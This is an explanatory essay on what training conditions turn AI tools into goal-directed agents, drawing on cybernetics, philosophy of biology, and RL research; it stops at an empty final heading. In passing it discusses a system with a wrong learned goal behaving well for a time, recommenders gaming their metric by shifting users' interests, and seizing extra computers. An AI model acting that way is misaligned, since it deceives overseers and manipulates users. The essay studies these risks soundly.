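# What training conditions turn highly capable tools into goal-directed agents

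## What separates a tool from a goal-directed agent?

AI researchers commonly distinguish tools from agents. A tool reports an answer and leaves the decision and the action to its user, whereas an agent chooses its own actions to influence what happens later. A calculator is a tool, and a program that trades shares without asking for approval is closer to an agent. Many systems fall in between, and a system can become more like an agent when its developers train it further or connect it to other software. Goal-directedness, a related notion, is the extent to which a system's behaviour centres on bringing about some outcome, by varied routes and despite obstacles. The distinction matters for safety because a person can reject a tool's bad answer, but an agent may already have acted on it, and a strongly goal-directed agent may work around the person who objects.

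### One route planner in three versions

A program that finds excellent routes through a city could be used in three ways. It could show the best route on a screen and let a person decide whether to follow it. It could steer a car along the route. Or it could run a delivery van unattended for several weeks and pay for tolls, charging and repairs out of a budget.

Suppose three programs find routes equally well, but one displays the route, one drives the car, and one runs a delivery van unattended for several weeks. When the program only displays the route, a person stands between its answer and the effects. When it drives, its output moves the car directly, and the car's new position becomes input to the next calculation. Running unattended lengthens the horizon, which is how far ahead the consequences of an action count, from one trip to several weeks. It also creates a use for instrumental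 behaviour, meaning actions taken only to make a later result possible, such as charging the van so that it can deliver parcels the next day.

Neither step determines how goal-directed the planner is. The unattended version might follow fixed rules, such as charging at the nearest station whenever the battery falls below 20%, and keep following them even when a strike has closed that station and deliveries are falling behind. The display version could be more goal-directed than it looks. If its developers had trained it on how often people reopen the app, it might have learned to pick routes for their effect on the user's habits, even though it never controls the vehicle.

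Autonomy, or how much a system does without outside direction, also varies separately from the breadth of its abilities. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rated four systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, causal impact, the complexity of the goals they can pursue, and generality. Waymo's self-driving car got 4 for autonomy but 2 for generality, because it only drives. The chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 got 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, got 1 for impact, because its moves affect only the game. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the systems are old, but the four dimensions clearly do not rise and fall together.

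People can change a system's autonomy without changing its abilities. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks its user by default to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users switched on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced jumps. Anthropic infers that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. That seems plausible, although the product and its users also changed over those months.

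Capability and goal-directedness come apart as well. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully a model uses the abilities it has. In one task a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from three to five blocks, using a measuring action that returned noisy heights. The researchers separately tested how well each model could estimate a single block's height when that was its whole job. From this they simulated the towers it would build if it measured just as carefully in the larger task. Their score is

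GD = (actual result − random result) / (full-use result − random result)

where each term is an average over many runs. Suppose that random choice yields towers of 15 cm, that a model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and that the model in fact averages 16 cm. Its score is then 0.5. A model with poor measuring skill can still score 1 if it does its best. Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements, and prompts that urged them to try harder helped only somewhat. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores say little about current ones. The measure also covers only goals that an experimenter hands to the model, and would miss any that the model had picked up unasked.

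### Computing an answer and acting on it

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that tools are safer to build than agents, and defined the two so that they differ in a single instruction. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then presents that calculation to the user, including the likely consequences of A and the other actions that scored well, whereas an agent executes A. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best. A version that also drove the route would be an agent under this definition.

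Karnofsky stated that the scheme requires programmers to be able to separate the first line from the second. Most software of the time met this condition, but a trained neural network does not meet it in the same way. Its developers write a procedure that adjusts billions of numerical weights, which the network then uses to compute its outputs. They do not write a line that scores actions, so they cannot keep that line and delete the next one. They do not write P either, and although they know what they rewarded, they do not know what standard, if any, the network uses to compare its options.

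Computing and choosing also overlap when a language model writes a long answer. It produces the answer piece by piece, and each piece becomes input for the next, so choosing what to work on next is part of the calculation. If the model searches the web along the way, the data set D is no longer fixed, and each search is itself an action. Karnofsky's answer to this last point was that a tool could take its data as given, perhaps with a few safe ways of fetching more, and otherwise recommend to its user what to collect. Developers can still build systems like that, but an assistant that decides for itself what to look up is a different design.

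One distinction that does survive is whether a program outside the network acts on its outputs. The words "turn left" steer nothing until another program passes them to a motor. If developers leave that program out, the network's outputs are only reports again, but this does not determine what goal, if any, shaped them. Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* raises a related worry that developers may be unable to produce a very capable system without giving it goals at some point, and that a supposed tool could keep fragments of those goals. Whether that happens depends on how the system was developed.

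### How developers make a present-day system

Most of the systems now in dispute are large language models, which developers train in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of a large body of text. It gets feedback based on how much probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Its predictions do not affect the text it is given later in pretraining.

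After pretraining, a network continues text, and may continue a question with more questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as requests paired with good answers. The feedback works as before, except that it now measures how closely the network's output matches a chosen example.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the network produces its own answers or actions and receives a numerical reward for them, with no example answer to copy. Training makes whatever led to reward more likely. With outcome reward, the reward depends only on the final result, such as whether a finished program passes its tests, so the network has to find the intermediate steps itself.

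Constitutional AI, a method in which a written list of principles guides training, uses both kinds of feedback. According to TDWI (2026), a trade publisher on data and analytics, the model first drafts an answer, criticises the draft against the principles and rewrites it, and the rewritten answers serve as examples for supervised training. In the RL phase, the model writes two answers to the same request and a separate model judges which is better. The principles therefore shape both the examples the model imitates and the judgments of its own answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in capability come increasingly from techniques applied after pretraining, which developers call post-training.

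In deployment, the last stage, a model runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it instructions, memory, tools and repeated turns. The scaffold sends the model a task and a list of tools, runs the command the model writes, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. Feedback at this stage consists of tool results, error messages and users' replies, which enter the model's input but normally don't change its weights. The same model can therefore be a chatbot in one scaffold and a coding agent in another, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that its profile may differ greatly between the two.

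In its study of autonomy, Anthropic noted that there is no agreed definition of an agent and defined one as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. This makes agents easy to count, because a company can see tool calls in its records. But it classifies systems by their equipment, so the fixed-rule van would count as an agent.

Dispositions learned in one stage of training carry over to others, so a model's behaviour as an agent may depend a good deal on training in which it never acted as one. Anthropic found that training a model on a small set of chats in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas cut its rate of misbehaviour to zero on a test where it had to handle such dilemmas itself by calling tools. The training chats involved no tools. Separately, training on documents in the style of pretraining text, including stories about AIs that behave admirably, improved the model's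 conduct, and the improvement lasted through later RL.

### What training rewards and what the system pursues

The training objective is the quantity that training increases or reduces. The learned goal, if there is one, is the outcome that the trained system pursues. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, illustrated this distinction with insects in a 2020 analysis of agency. Evolution gave insects instincts that sustain complex societies, although no insect aims to sustain one. An AI system might likewise trade shares very well, and gain great power by doing so, without having power as a goal.

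Suppose the driving planner is trained to minimise trip time. A network could do well by pursuing quick arrival, by pursuing whatever stops the trip timer, or by following habits, such as preferring wide roads, with no goal behind them. All three may produce the same driving on the training roads and differ only when something changes, such as a fault that lets the car stop the timer while parked at the kerb. Ngo made the same point about a system rewarded for solving mathematical problems. If it never had a chance to seize more computers during training, we couldn't tell from its reward whether it had learned to solve problems by any available means or only by thinking about them.

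Good performance is therefore weak evidence about the learned goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that this evidence grows weaker as systems become more capable, because a system with the wrong goal may find it useful to behave well for a time. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), its description of the character it hopes to give its models, that flawed training may leave a model with flawed values that nobody intended, possibly without the model being aware of them.

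### Ngo's traits and thesis

A system could have a learned goal and still pursue it weakly. Ngo divided goal-directed agency into six traits and treated each as a spectrum. The right-hand column applies them to the van.

| Trait | What it involves | In the unattended planner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Representing itself as part of the world, with effects on it | It counts its own van in its traffic forecast |
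| Planning | Considering many possible sequences of actions, including long ones | It compares schedules for the whole week |
| Consequentialism | Choosing among plans by the value of their outcomes | It drops a habitual route when another delivers more |
| Scale | Responding to effects that are distant or late | It pays for a repair now to avoid a breakdown in week three |
| Coherence | Working as a whole toward the plan it judges best | Its spending and its routing serve the same schedule |
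| Flexibility | Changing the plan as circumstances change | It finds another charger when a strike shuts the usual one |

A calculator probably has none of these traits. Ngo argued that a satellite navigator has a little consequentialism, because it reroutes drivers around congestion. He also noted that people fall short of the full set, since they often follow rules whatever the outcome. A system that answers hard questions could lack planning or consequentialism altogether.

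Ngo therefore argued that agency is a set of capabilities that develop only if training selects for them, so intelligence alone is not enough. He pointed to Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find hard is often easy for machines, and the reverse. Scientific reasoning might then be easier to build than goals and desires, which feel simple to people only because they evolved over such a long time. He also compared question-answering systems to the human visual system, which does sophisticated work without much of a goal. Both are analogies, and the second is shaky because the visual system evolved inside an animal that acts.

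But Ngo also expected intelligent systems to acquire the traits more easily, and training in rich environments to favour systems that think about the long-term effects of their actions. Some critics go much further and argue that any very capable system will be agentic by default, and that developers will struggle to prevent this. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as selection. Pretraining text comes from people who plan, so a network may predict it better by modelling their planning, even though nobody rewards the network for reaching an outcome. If a system trained only on prediction went on to pursue outcomes of its own over many steps, the strong form of the thesis would be hard to defend. If equally capable systems differed in goal-directedness depending on how developers had trained them, that would support the thesis.

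Biologists and philosophers faced a similar problem well before neural networks, when they asked what makes the behaviour of living things purposeful. One proposed answer is feedback, in which a system detects how far it is from a target state and acts to reduce the difference, as a body does with its temperature. Another is selection, in which a trait has a purpose because its past effects explain why it persisted. The heart's purpose is to pump blood, for example, because pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. A third is self-maintenance, in which an organism maintains the conditions it needs to exist, so some outcomes are good or bad for it.

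## Does a feedback loop give a system a goal?

Feedback occurs when what a system does changes what it later detects. When a thermostat switches on a heater, the room warms, and the thermostat then detects the higher temperature. Engineers had used feedback loops since at least the nineteenth century, but the idea that they could explain purpose came out of a wartime project. *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, who tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between the current state and an intended one. This became a founding idea of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

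### Purpose as control by error

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, described objects by their inputs and outputs and deliberately ignored their inner structure. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A clock runs in an orderly way but has no final condition to reach. A gun can serve its owner's purpose, but it works just as well when the owner fires at random. By contrast, they called a target-seeking torpedo intrinsically purposeful.

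They had a particular kind of feedback in mind. Some amplifiers return part of their output as input, which is feedback in a broad sense, but the returning signal only adds to the original one. In negative feedback, the system's distance from its goal controls what it does next. If x is the current state, r is the target and k is the strength of the correction, a simple version is

new x = x + k(r − x)

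which multiplies the error by 1 − k at every step. With k = 0.5 the error halves each time. With k = 1.5 the system overshoots, but each error is half the size of the last, so it still settles. With k = 2.5 each error is one and a half times as large as the last, and the system swings further and further from its target.

Rosenblueth and colleagues described a light-seeking machine with this fault. They compared it to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. These patients surely have the goal of drinking, so a system can have a goal and regularly fail to reach it.

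Feedback can also be more or less sophisticated. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to, while a cat runs toward where the mouse is about to be. A frog strikes at a fly too fast to get any feedback from the fly once the strike has begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues still counted the strike as purposeful, although they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. These claims are hard to reconcile. If the strike has a purpose, it most likely comes from natural selection rather than feedback.

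### Nagel's criteria and the marble in the bowl

The weak point of this account is the phrase "may be interpreted", since an observer can interpret almost anything as seeking the state it ends up in. The philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed testable criteria, and *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) defines the two main ones. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances, within a certain range, that would otherwise prevent the outcome.

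A thermostat set to 20 °C and connected to a heater and a cooler brings the room to 20 °C from 15 °C or from 25 °C, so it is plastic. If someone opens a window, it runs the heater for longer, so it is also persistent, at least until the weather is too cold for the heater to maintain 20 °C.

The bacterium *E. coli* also passes. It swims in straight runs separated by random tumbles, and because its runs are longer where food is more concentrated, it moves toward the food on average. It does this from many starting points, and if a current pushes it back, the same pattern tends to carry it up the gradient again. It corrects its course only on average, since no single tumble has to point toward the food.

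However, a marble in a bowl also passes both tests. It reaches the bottom from any side, and it rolls back when someone nudges it. Nagel therefore added that the variables governing the system must be independent, so that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. He illustrated this with the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed with any spread of the arms, since no law of nature connects the two. Similarly, if someone cuts a thermostat's wire, the heater can be on or off at any temperature. In the bacterium, molecular machinery links the food it detects to the flagellum that propels it. The marble doesn't meet Nagel's requirement, because the force on it follows directly from its position and the law of gravity.

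In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau argued that this condition fails however one reads it. If it requires two independent forces that restore the goal state, a steel pendulum hanging above a magnet meets it, because gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back. Nagel's later version requires the system's own structure to bring about the balance between disturbance and correction. The marble in the bowl meets that requirement too, because if the bowl shatters, nothing returns the marble to the bottom. Bedau blamed these failures on the attempt to define goals without reference to value.

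Another way to exclude the marble is to test whether it can get around obstacles. *The Road to Wanting*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, describes an object rolling down a mountain that starts to look as if it wants to be lower when it keeps changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines. A marble would stop in the first deep dent. An ordinary thermostat also does poorly on this test, because if the heater breaks, it keeps calling for heat and tries nothing else. Since goal-directedness comes in degrees, the marble can rank at or near zero, the thermostat a little above it, and systems that can find new routes much higher.

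Even when a system clearly passes the tests, they may not settle what its goal is. If someone puts a hot lamp beside the thermostat's sensor, the thermostat will hold the sensor at 20 °C while the room goes cold. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses a natural case, freshwater plankton that move up and down through the day. The plankton respond mainly to light, but the behaviour probably evolved because of an advantage that varies with light, such as avoiding predators.

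The problem is worse when the system fails. Judging by its posture alone, a cat crouching at an empty mousehole could be waiting for a mouse or a bird. We could try to define its goal by what it would have done, such as chasing a mouse if one had appeared, but Tugby argues that the most obvious definitions of this kind either face counterexamples or become vacuous. Okasha concludes that observed behaviour leaves the goal heavily underdetermined, and that it is better to look at what is going on inside the system.

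### Where the target comes from

As Okasha explains, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr held that a goal-directed process has an endpoint and follows an evolved program inside the organism, by which he mainly meant instructions in DNA. A salmon's homing behaviour, for example, has the stream where the salmon hatched as its endpoint. The program exists before the process begins, so a future state doesn't have to cause a present one. Mayr agreed that feedback often helps a process reach its endpoint despite disturbances, but he thought it only improves precision. In his view, the process is goal-directed because the program that starts it contains the goal.

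A thermostat's feedback loop keeps a room at 20 °C, but the person who set the dial chose that temperature. The same loop would hold the room at 17 °C just as well.

Mayr's own appeal to programs has held up less well. Nagel objected that the knee reflex follows a program too, and few people would call it goal-directed. Okasha adds that the genome reacts to its surroundings and is not a fixed store of instructions, so "program" is at best a metaphor. Okasha prefers to explain goal-directedness by an inner state that represents the goal. The system compares this goal with its actual state, then acts to change the actual state. A thermostat's setting is a crude example. It is much less clear that anything inside a tadpole represents the adult frog in this way, and Okasha allows that people may simply be projecting goals onto a mix of different processes. But the objection to feedback doesn't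 depend on genetic programs. A system can't correct an error without some standard for what counts as one, and the presence of a feedback loop doesn't explain where that standard comes from.

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, instead hold that a system is goal-directed when a larger structure, which they call a field, guides a smaller thing inside it. A dung beetle uses polarised light in the sky to roll its ball away from the dung pile in a straight line, over stones and through grass. When experimenters fitted beetles with small shields that blocked the view overhead, the beetles could no longer find their way. The beetle's nerves and muscles are necessary, but they don't contain the information about which way to go.

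Babcock and McShea argue that a system is an agent only if guidance of this kind occurs within it. A swimmer carried out to sea by a rip current is goal-directed but not an agent. A swimmer who heads out to escape noisy children is an agent, because large patterns of brain activity, corresponding to a wish for quiet, direct the smaller parts that control the muscles.

This theory explains why feedback needs signals from outside, but it applies very broadly. It makes a rock falling down a well minimally goal-directed, and it gives a hurricane some agency because the rotating air directs the eye within it. It also implies that a bacterium has more agency where there is no food gradient, because nothing outside is steering it, even though it wanders aimlessly and eventually starves. Babcock and McShea accept this result. But they define agency as freedom from outside control, and a system could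 have a lot of that freedom without pursuing any outcome, so their measure is of limited use for distinguishing tools from goal-directed agents.

### A thermostat and a prompted language model

Feedback still has strong defenders, including the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who places it at the centre of his account of animal minds. His *Agency and Intentionality* (2025) argues that evolution can't prepare organisms for every contingency, so some have evolved as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how to act in the current situation and monitor whether their actions are working. A blog post by emptywheel, *free will agency and evolution* (2023), discusses an earlier book of Tomasello's and compares this organisation to a thermostat.

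In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), Tomasello recommended that people who want more human-like AI study how biological agents evolved. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Goal-Directed Agency*, an unsigned web summary, the article claims that a thermostat has a goal state, senses the temperature, compares the two and acts on its own to reduce the difference, and that current AI systems lack this. A language model responds to a stimulus, however sophisticated its computation. Orange Pill Wiki's *Goal-Directed Agency*, a similar summary, adds that Tomasello thinks AI systems that perceive and act in a physical or virtual environment could qualify as agents. The contrast is worth testing, though these secondhand accounts may not give Tomasello's exact position.

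Not everyone would rank the two devices this way. *The Embodied Hijack* puts thermostats and large language models together on its lowest level, because both turn inputs into outputs and neither maintains a boundary or has a stake in its own persistence. It puts a bacterium one level up. The disagreement is about whether correcting errors is enough to give a system a goal or whether the system must also keep itself going.

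Suppose a language model replaced the thermostat. Every minute, a scaffold sends the model the room's temperature and an instruction to keep the room at 20 °C, then passes the model's reply, "heat on" or "heat off", to the heater. This system has a target, a measurement, a comparison and an action that nobody needs to approve. If the thermostat has the form of an agent, so does this system. Yet the network could be the same one that answers questions in a chatbot. Tomasello's contrast therefore holds for a model that answers one prompt and stops, but not for language models in general.

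Coding agents already work in a similar way, using failed tests as feedback where a thermostat uses temperature. A model can do more than a thermostat, since it may try a different approach when the first one fails.

Suppose someone deletes the instruction to keep the room at 20 °C and changes nothing else. The model still receives temperatures and its replies still reach the heater, so the loop is intact, but it no longer contains a target. The model might infer that someone wants a comfortable room, or it might just comment on the weather. Any remaining steering would have to come from what the model learned in training.

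As a model writes an answer, each piece of text feeds back into the next. This feedback is more like the amplifier's than the torpedo's, because by itself it includes no measure of the distance to a goal. A model that notices and fixes an arithmetic mistake is correcting an error, but it can judge the error only against its own estimate of the right answer.

So it makes little sense to ask whether a language model is an agent without specifying what people have connected to it. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) examines both the models and the extensions that people use to make them agent-like. Knowing the connections isn't enough, though, because two models in identical loops may respond to errors very differently. *Interrogating artificial agency* concludes that judgements about a system's agency must draw on both its architecture and its behaviour, and the heater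 example supports that.

### When a learner can change its own inputs

People build thermostats and coding agents with feedback loops on purpose, but machine learning systems can also end up in loops that nobody planned. For example, a program that recommends news articles may change what its users are interested in and whether they come back, so its outputs affect its later inputs. An image classifier that mistakes a dog for a cat, by contrast, doesn't change which photograph it receives next.

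Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied what learning systems do with this kind of influence. If developers judge a recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks, it can score better by getting better at prediction or by changing its audience into one that is easier to predict. In the paper's terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and it is hidden otherwise. A feedback loop can make an incentive present, and the paper investigates what reveals it.

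They built two simple tests. In one, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, and training penalises the squared error, so the best guess for each number is zero. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step. Guessing g adds g² to the expected squared error, so a guess just above 0.5 adds a little over 0.25 to the current error. If the first number normally has a variance of 1, that guess also reduces the expected error on the next step by 1. A learner that minimises only its current error should still guess zero.

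The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, even though both would do better if they both cooperated. In this version, the learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always defects averages −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the horizon to a single step, so that future rewards did not count, and ordinary training then almost always produced defection, as intended. In the prediction test, too, ordinary learners almost never took the bargain.

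The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and compares them at regular intervals. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly changes settings such as how fast each one learns. With large populations, learners now often failed both tests by sacrificing present performance for later gains, even though the reward and the prediction error were the same as before.

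The outer loop had this effect because it compared learners after their earlier moves had taken effect. A learner that happened to cooperate just before a comparison would enter the final round in a better position and score well, and the outer loop would copy it. This could happen without any learner needing to look ahead. Larger populations made it more likely that some learner would cooperate a lot by chance, and shorter intervals between comparisons gave the outer loop more opportunities to copy it.

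But cooperation also appeared when the outer loop compared learners after every step, which a longer time scale can't explain. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a correlation between consecutive steps was responsible. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it gets the benefit of that earlier cooperation and looks better than its rivals.

They ran two further experiments to separate these explanations. In one, an outer loop adjusted learners according to their total reward over each interval, and cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. In the other, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. The learner still had a one-step horizon, but it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs because its estimates didn't separate the effect of a move from that of the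 situation in which it usually made the move. An outer loop is therefore one way to bring out the behaviour, but setting the horizon to one step doesn't guarantee a short-sighted system.

A remedy called context swapping moves learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefits whichever learner comes next. In these tests, it brought the behaviour down to near its original level, although learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time when there were only ten of them and the intervals lasted one step.

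Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article to a user always increased that user's interest in the topic, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much they liked what they saw. Some drift was therefore inevitable, and the experiment measured how much the outer loop, population-based training, added. Over 20 runs with 20 recommenders each, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users sooner. Typically only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps. When compared at the same accuracy, population-based training showed more drift than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, and less drift below that. Context swapping did not help here.

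That threshold may mean that more capable learners are better at exploiting such loops. But it comes from a very small network and invented users, so it is weak evidence about real recommenders.

It would also be a stretch to say that these learners had acquired goals. In the prisoner's dilemma test, a learner's policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting. The learner could not represent the next round or compare plans. If someone had reversed the rewards, it would have kept cooperating until further training changed the number. By Nagel's standards the learner itself was hardly persistent, and the training process around it made the correction.

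A feedback loop lets a system affect what it will face later, and it can carry the signals the system needs to correct its errors. But the recommender had its feedback loop with or without the outer training loop, which changed how strongly training favoured the learners that benefited from that feedback. A person sets a thermostat's target, whereas population-based training has only a rule for which learners to copy. Copying whichever learners have done well is a form of selection.

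## Does selection by training give a system goals of its own?

Training resembles natural selection in that both preserve things because of their effects. On the selected-effects theory, a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology, a trait's function is the effect that explains why selection preserved it. The heart's function is to pump blood, because that effect explains why animals have hearts. Hearts also make a thumping sound, but that isn't why animals have them. When developers train a neural network, combinations of weights that produce good outputs persist and the others change, so the network's features may acquire functions in a similar way. Whether the network as a whole acquires a goal is a harder question.

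### Functions, goals and plankton

A heart, unlike a glacier, has a function and can perform it badly, but nobody thinks a heart is an agent. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) explains the difference by attributing functions to parts and features, and goals to whole systems that interact with their surroundings over a series of steps.

Okasha makes a similar distinction and adds that an organism's traits must work together before it makes sense to treat it as having a goal. His example is an ant infected with a liver fluke. Most of the ant's behaviour helps it survive, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, allowing the parasite to complete its life cycle. Selection explains both behaviours, but they don't serve a single goal. Similarly, training could leave a network with many useful features that serve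 no common end.

When a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two can differ. In a 1973 paper, the philosopher Larry Wright discussed the plankton that change depth through the day. He argued that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which experimenters can check with artificial lamps, while the function of the behaviour is to keep their oxygen supply constant, since oxygen varies with sunlight. Okasha thinks oxygen is unlikely to be the reason and calls predator avoidance the leading hypothesis. Wright's argument still holds, because either benefit is only correlated with light level. Plankton under a lamp would presumably adjust their depth to it even if this did nothing to protect them.

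Okasha also concedes that when reaching a goal causes the benefit, as finding food causes nourishment, selection has favoured both, and which one to call the function is partly a matter of convention. Goal and function are clearly distinct only when the outcome the organism tracks and the benefit tend to occur together without the outcome causing the benefit.

### Butlin's argument

Butlin builds on the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that agency requires learning. A bird that learns to eat red pellets has a visual state that correlates with red pellets, and learning connects this state to pecking because of that correlation. A thermostat has a state that correlates with temperature, but an engineer connected that state to the heating, so on Dretske's view the thermostat isn't an agent.

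AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, passes Dretske's test. It has patterns of activity that correlate with pictures of pandas, and training connected those patterns to the label "panda" because of that correlation. But Butlin thinks it would be odd to call AlexNet an agent, since it classifies pictures without pursuing anything.

Butlin finds the missing condition by comparing supervised learning with RL. The two differ in feedback, and also in whether outputs affect later inputs. A supervised learner's output has no effect on its next input, whereas in RL each action affects which situation the system faces next. To do well over a whole episode, an RL system has to learn to reach situations from which it can get more reward later. Butlin therefore counts a system as an agent only if its outputs were shaped by learning that was sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs and rewards,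 and he sets the same condition for having a goal.

Q-learning shows how this sensitivity can arise. The learner keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each action it calculates the temporal-difference error,

error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward it just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the action that currently looks best there, and γ is a discount factor from 0 to 1 that determines how much later rewards count. It then adjusts Q(s, a) to reduce the error.

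In a game with two opening moves, the first pays 1 and ends the game. The second pays nothing but leads to a state where the learner can collect 10. All estimates start at zero, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the learner corrects half of each error. When it first tries the second move, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so its estimate for that move stays at zero. It then collects the 10 and raises its estimate for that later action to 5. The next time it tries the second move, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for that move rises to 2.25, which is already more than the 1 the first move pays. With practice, this estimate approaches 0.9 × 10 = 9.

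The learner now ranks the second move higher because of what it leads to, although the move itself earns no reward. The second move is worth 10γ, so at γ = 0 it would be worth nothing and the learner would rank the first move higher. The ranking switches at γ = 0.1, even though the game and the rewards stay the same.

This learner stores values but doesn't predict what will happen. If someone removed the 10 after training, it would choose the second move six more times before its estimate fell below 1. A system that planned with an up-to-date model of the game could switch at once. Butlin says his account isn't meant to capture the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour in animals. A system can therefore have a goal in his sense but few of the traits on Ngo's list.

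Some RL methods, such as Monte Carlo control, track even less. The learner plays many complete episodes, averages the total reward that followed each action in each state, and favours the actions with higher averages. Butlin considers this enough for agency, because the consequences of an action still affect how the learner changes. Training a language model with outcome reward works similarly.

### Four hard cases

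Butlin argues that learning from reward isn't enough to make a system an agent. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly chooses among several levers with random payouts and must learn which pays best. Its choices never change the situation it faces next, so it can't learn to do one thing for the sake of another, and Butlin says that such systems are not generally agents. This matters for chatbots because, if developers reward each reply separately, training doesn't reward the model for steering a conversation toward a better later exchange. The model can still learn to choose early words that improve the rest of a reply.

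Butlin's second case is a planner that never learned. A programmer gives it a complete model of the environment, and it searches for the sequence of actions that earns the most reward. Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its knowledge came from the programmer. This is hard to accept if the aim is to distinguish agents from tools, because a planner connected to a vehicle would select every turn for its later effects.

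Engineers often fix a system's weights after training. Butlin still counts such a system as an agent, because its past learning explains its outputs. But he doesn't count a system as an agent if supervised learning trained it to copy what an RL agent would do in each state. The RL agent acts as it does because of the effects of its actions, whereas the copy was only trained to match examples.

Butlin accepts that two systems could therefore behave identically even though only one is an agent, and that a perfect replica of an adult human that formed by chance in a swamp wouldn't be an agent at first. His main argument against relying on present mechanisms is that AlexNet and a simple Q-learning game player produce their outputs for very different reasons, though neither does much reasoning at the moment it acts.

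That argument works well for explaining how a system came to act as it does, but less well for predicting what it will do. Two networks with the same architecture and weights will respond the same way to any input, whatever their histories. A copy that matches the original only on its training examples may differ elsewhere, and its history can then help us guess how. History also matters if training resumes, because RL would adapt the original to a new reward, whereas the copy would need new examples. We should judge whether a deployed system is a tool or an agent by its present mechanism and connections, using its history as evidence about the mechanism.

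In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) also gives a system's present mechanisms a role in agency. Butlin argues that RL systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that use a model of the environment to search ahead may reasonably count as acting for reasons.

The name of a training method can also be misleading, because a supervised learner can sit inside a larger process that is sensitive to later effects. The outer loop in the number-prediction test by Krueger and colleagues was such a process. A company might create another by keeping whichever version of a product retained the most users.

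Butlin concluded that large language models are not agents straight after pretraining. Their outputs during pretraining do not affect their later inputs, so they cannot learn to exploit such effects. Instrumental behaviour would be useful when they later write long texts, but Butlin argued that pretraining could not have taught it. But he thought that a model's ability to predict how a user would reply was a crucial step toward agency, because the model would then need only a way to evaluate future states of the conversation and choose its words accordingly.

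According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of university teaching slides, Butlin took a less strict view in 2024. He considered plain language models borderline agents, because they may learn systematically from material in the prompt. He accepted, with qualifications, that chatbots tuned with RL on human ratings are agents. He also accepted that some language-model systems with memory and reflection are agents.

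### Which goal does training select?

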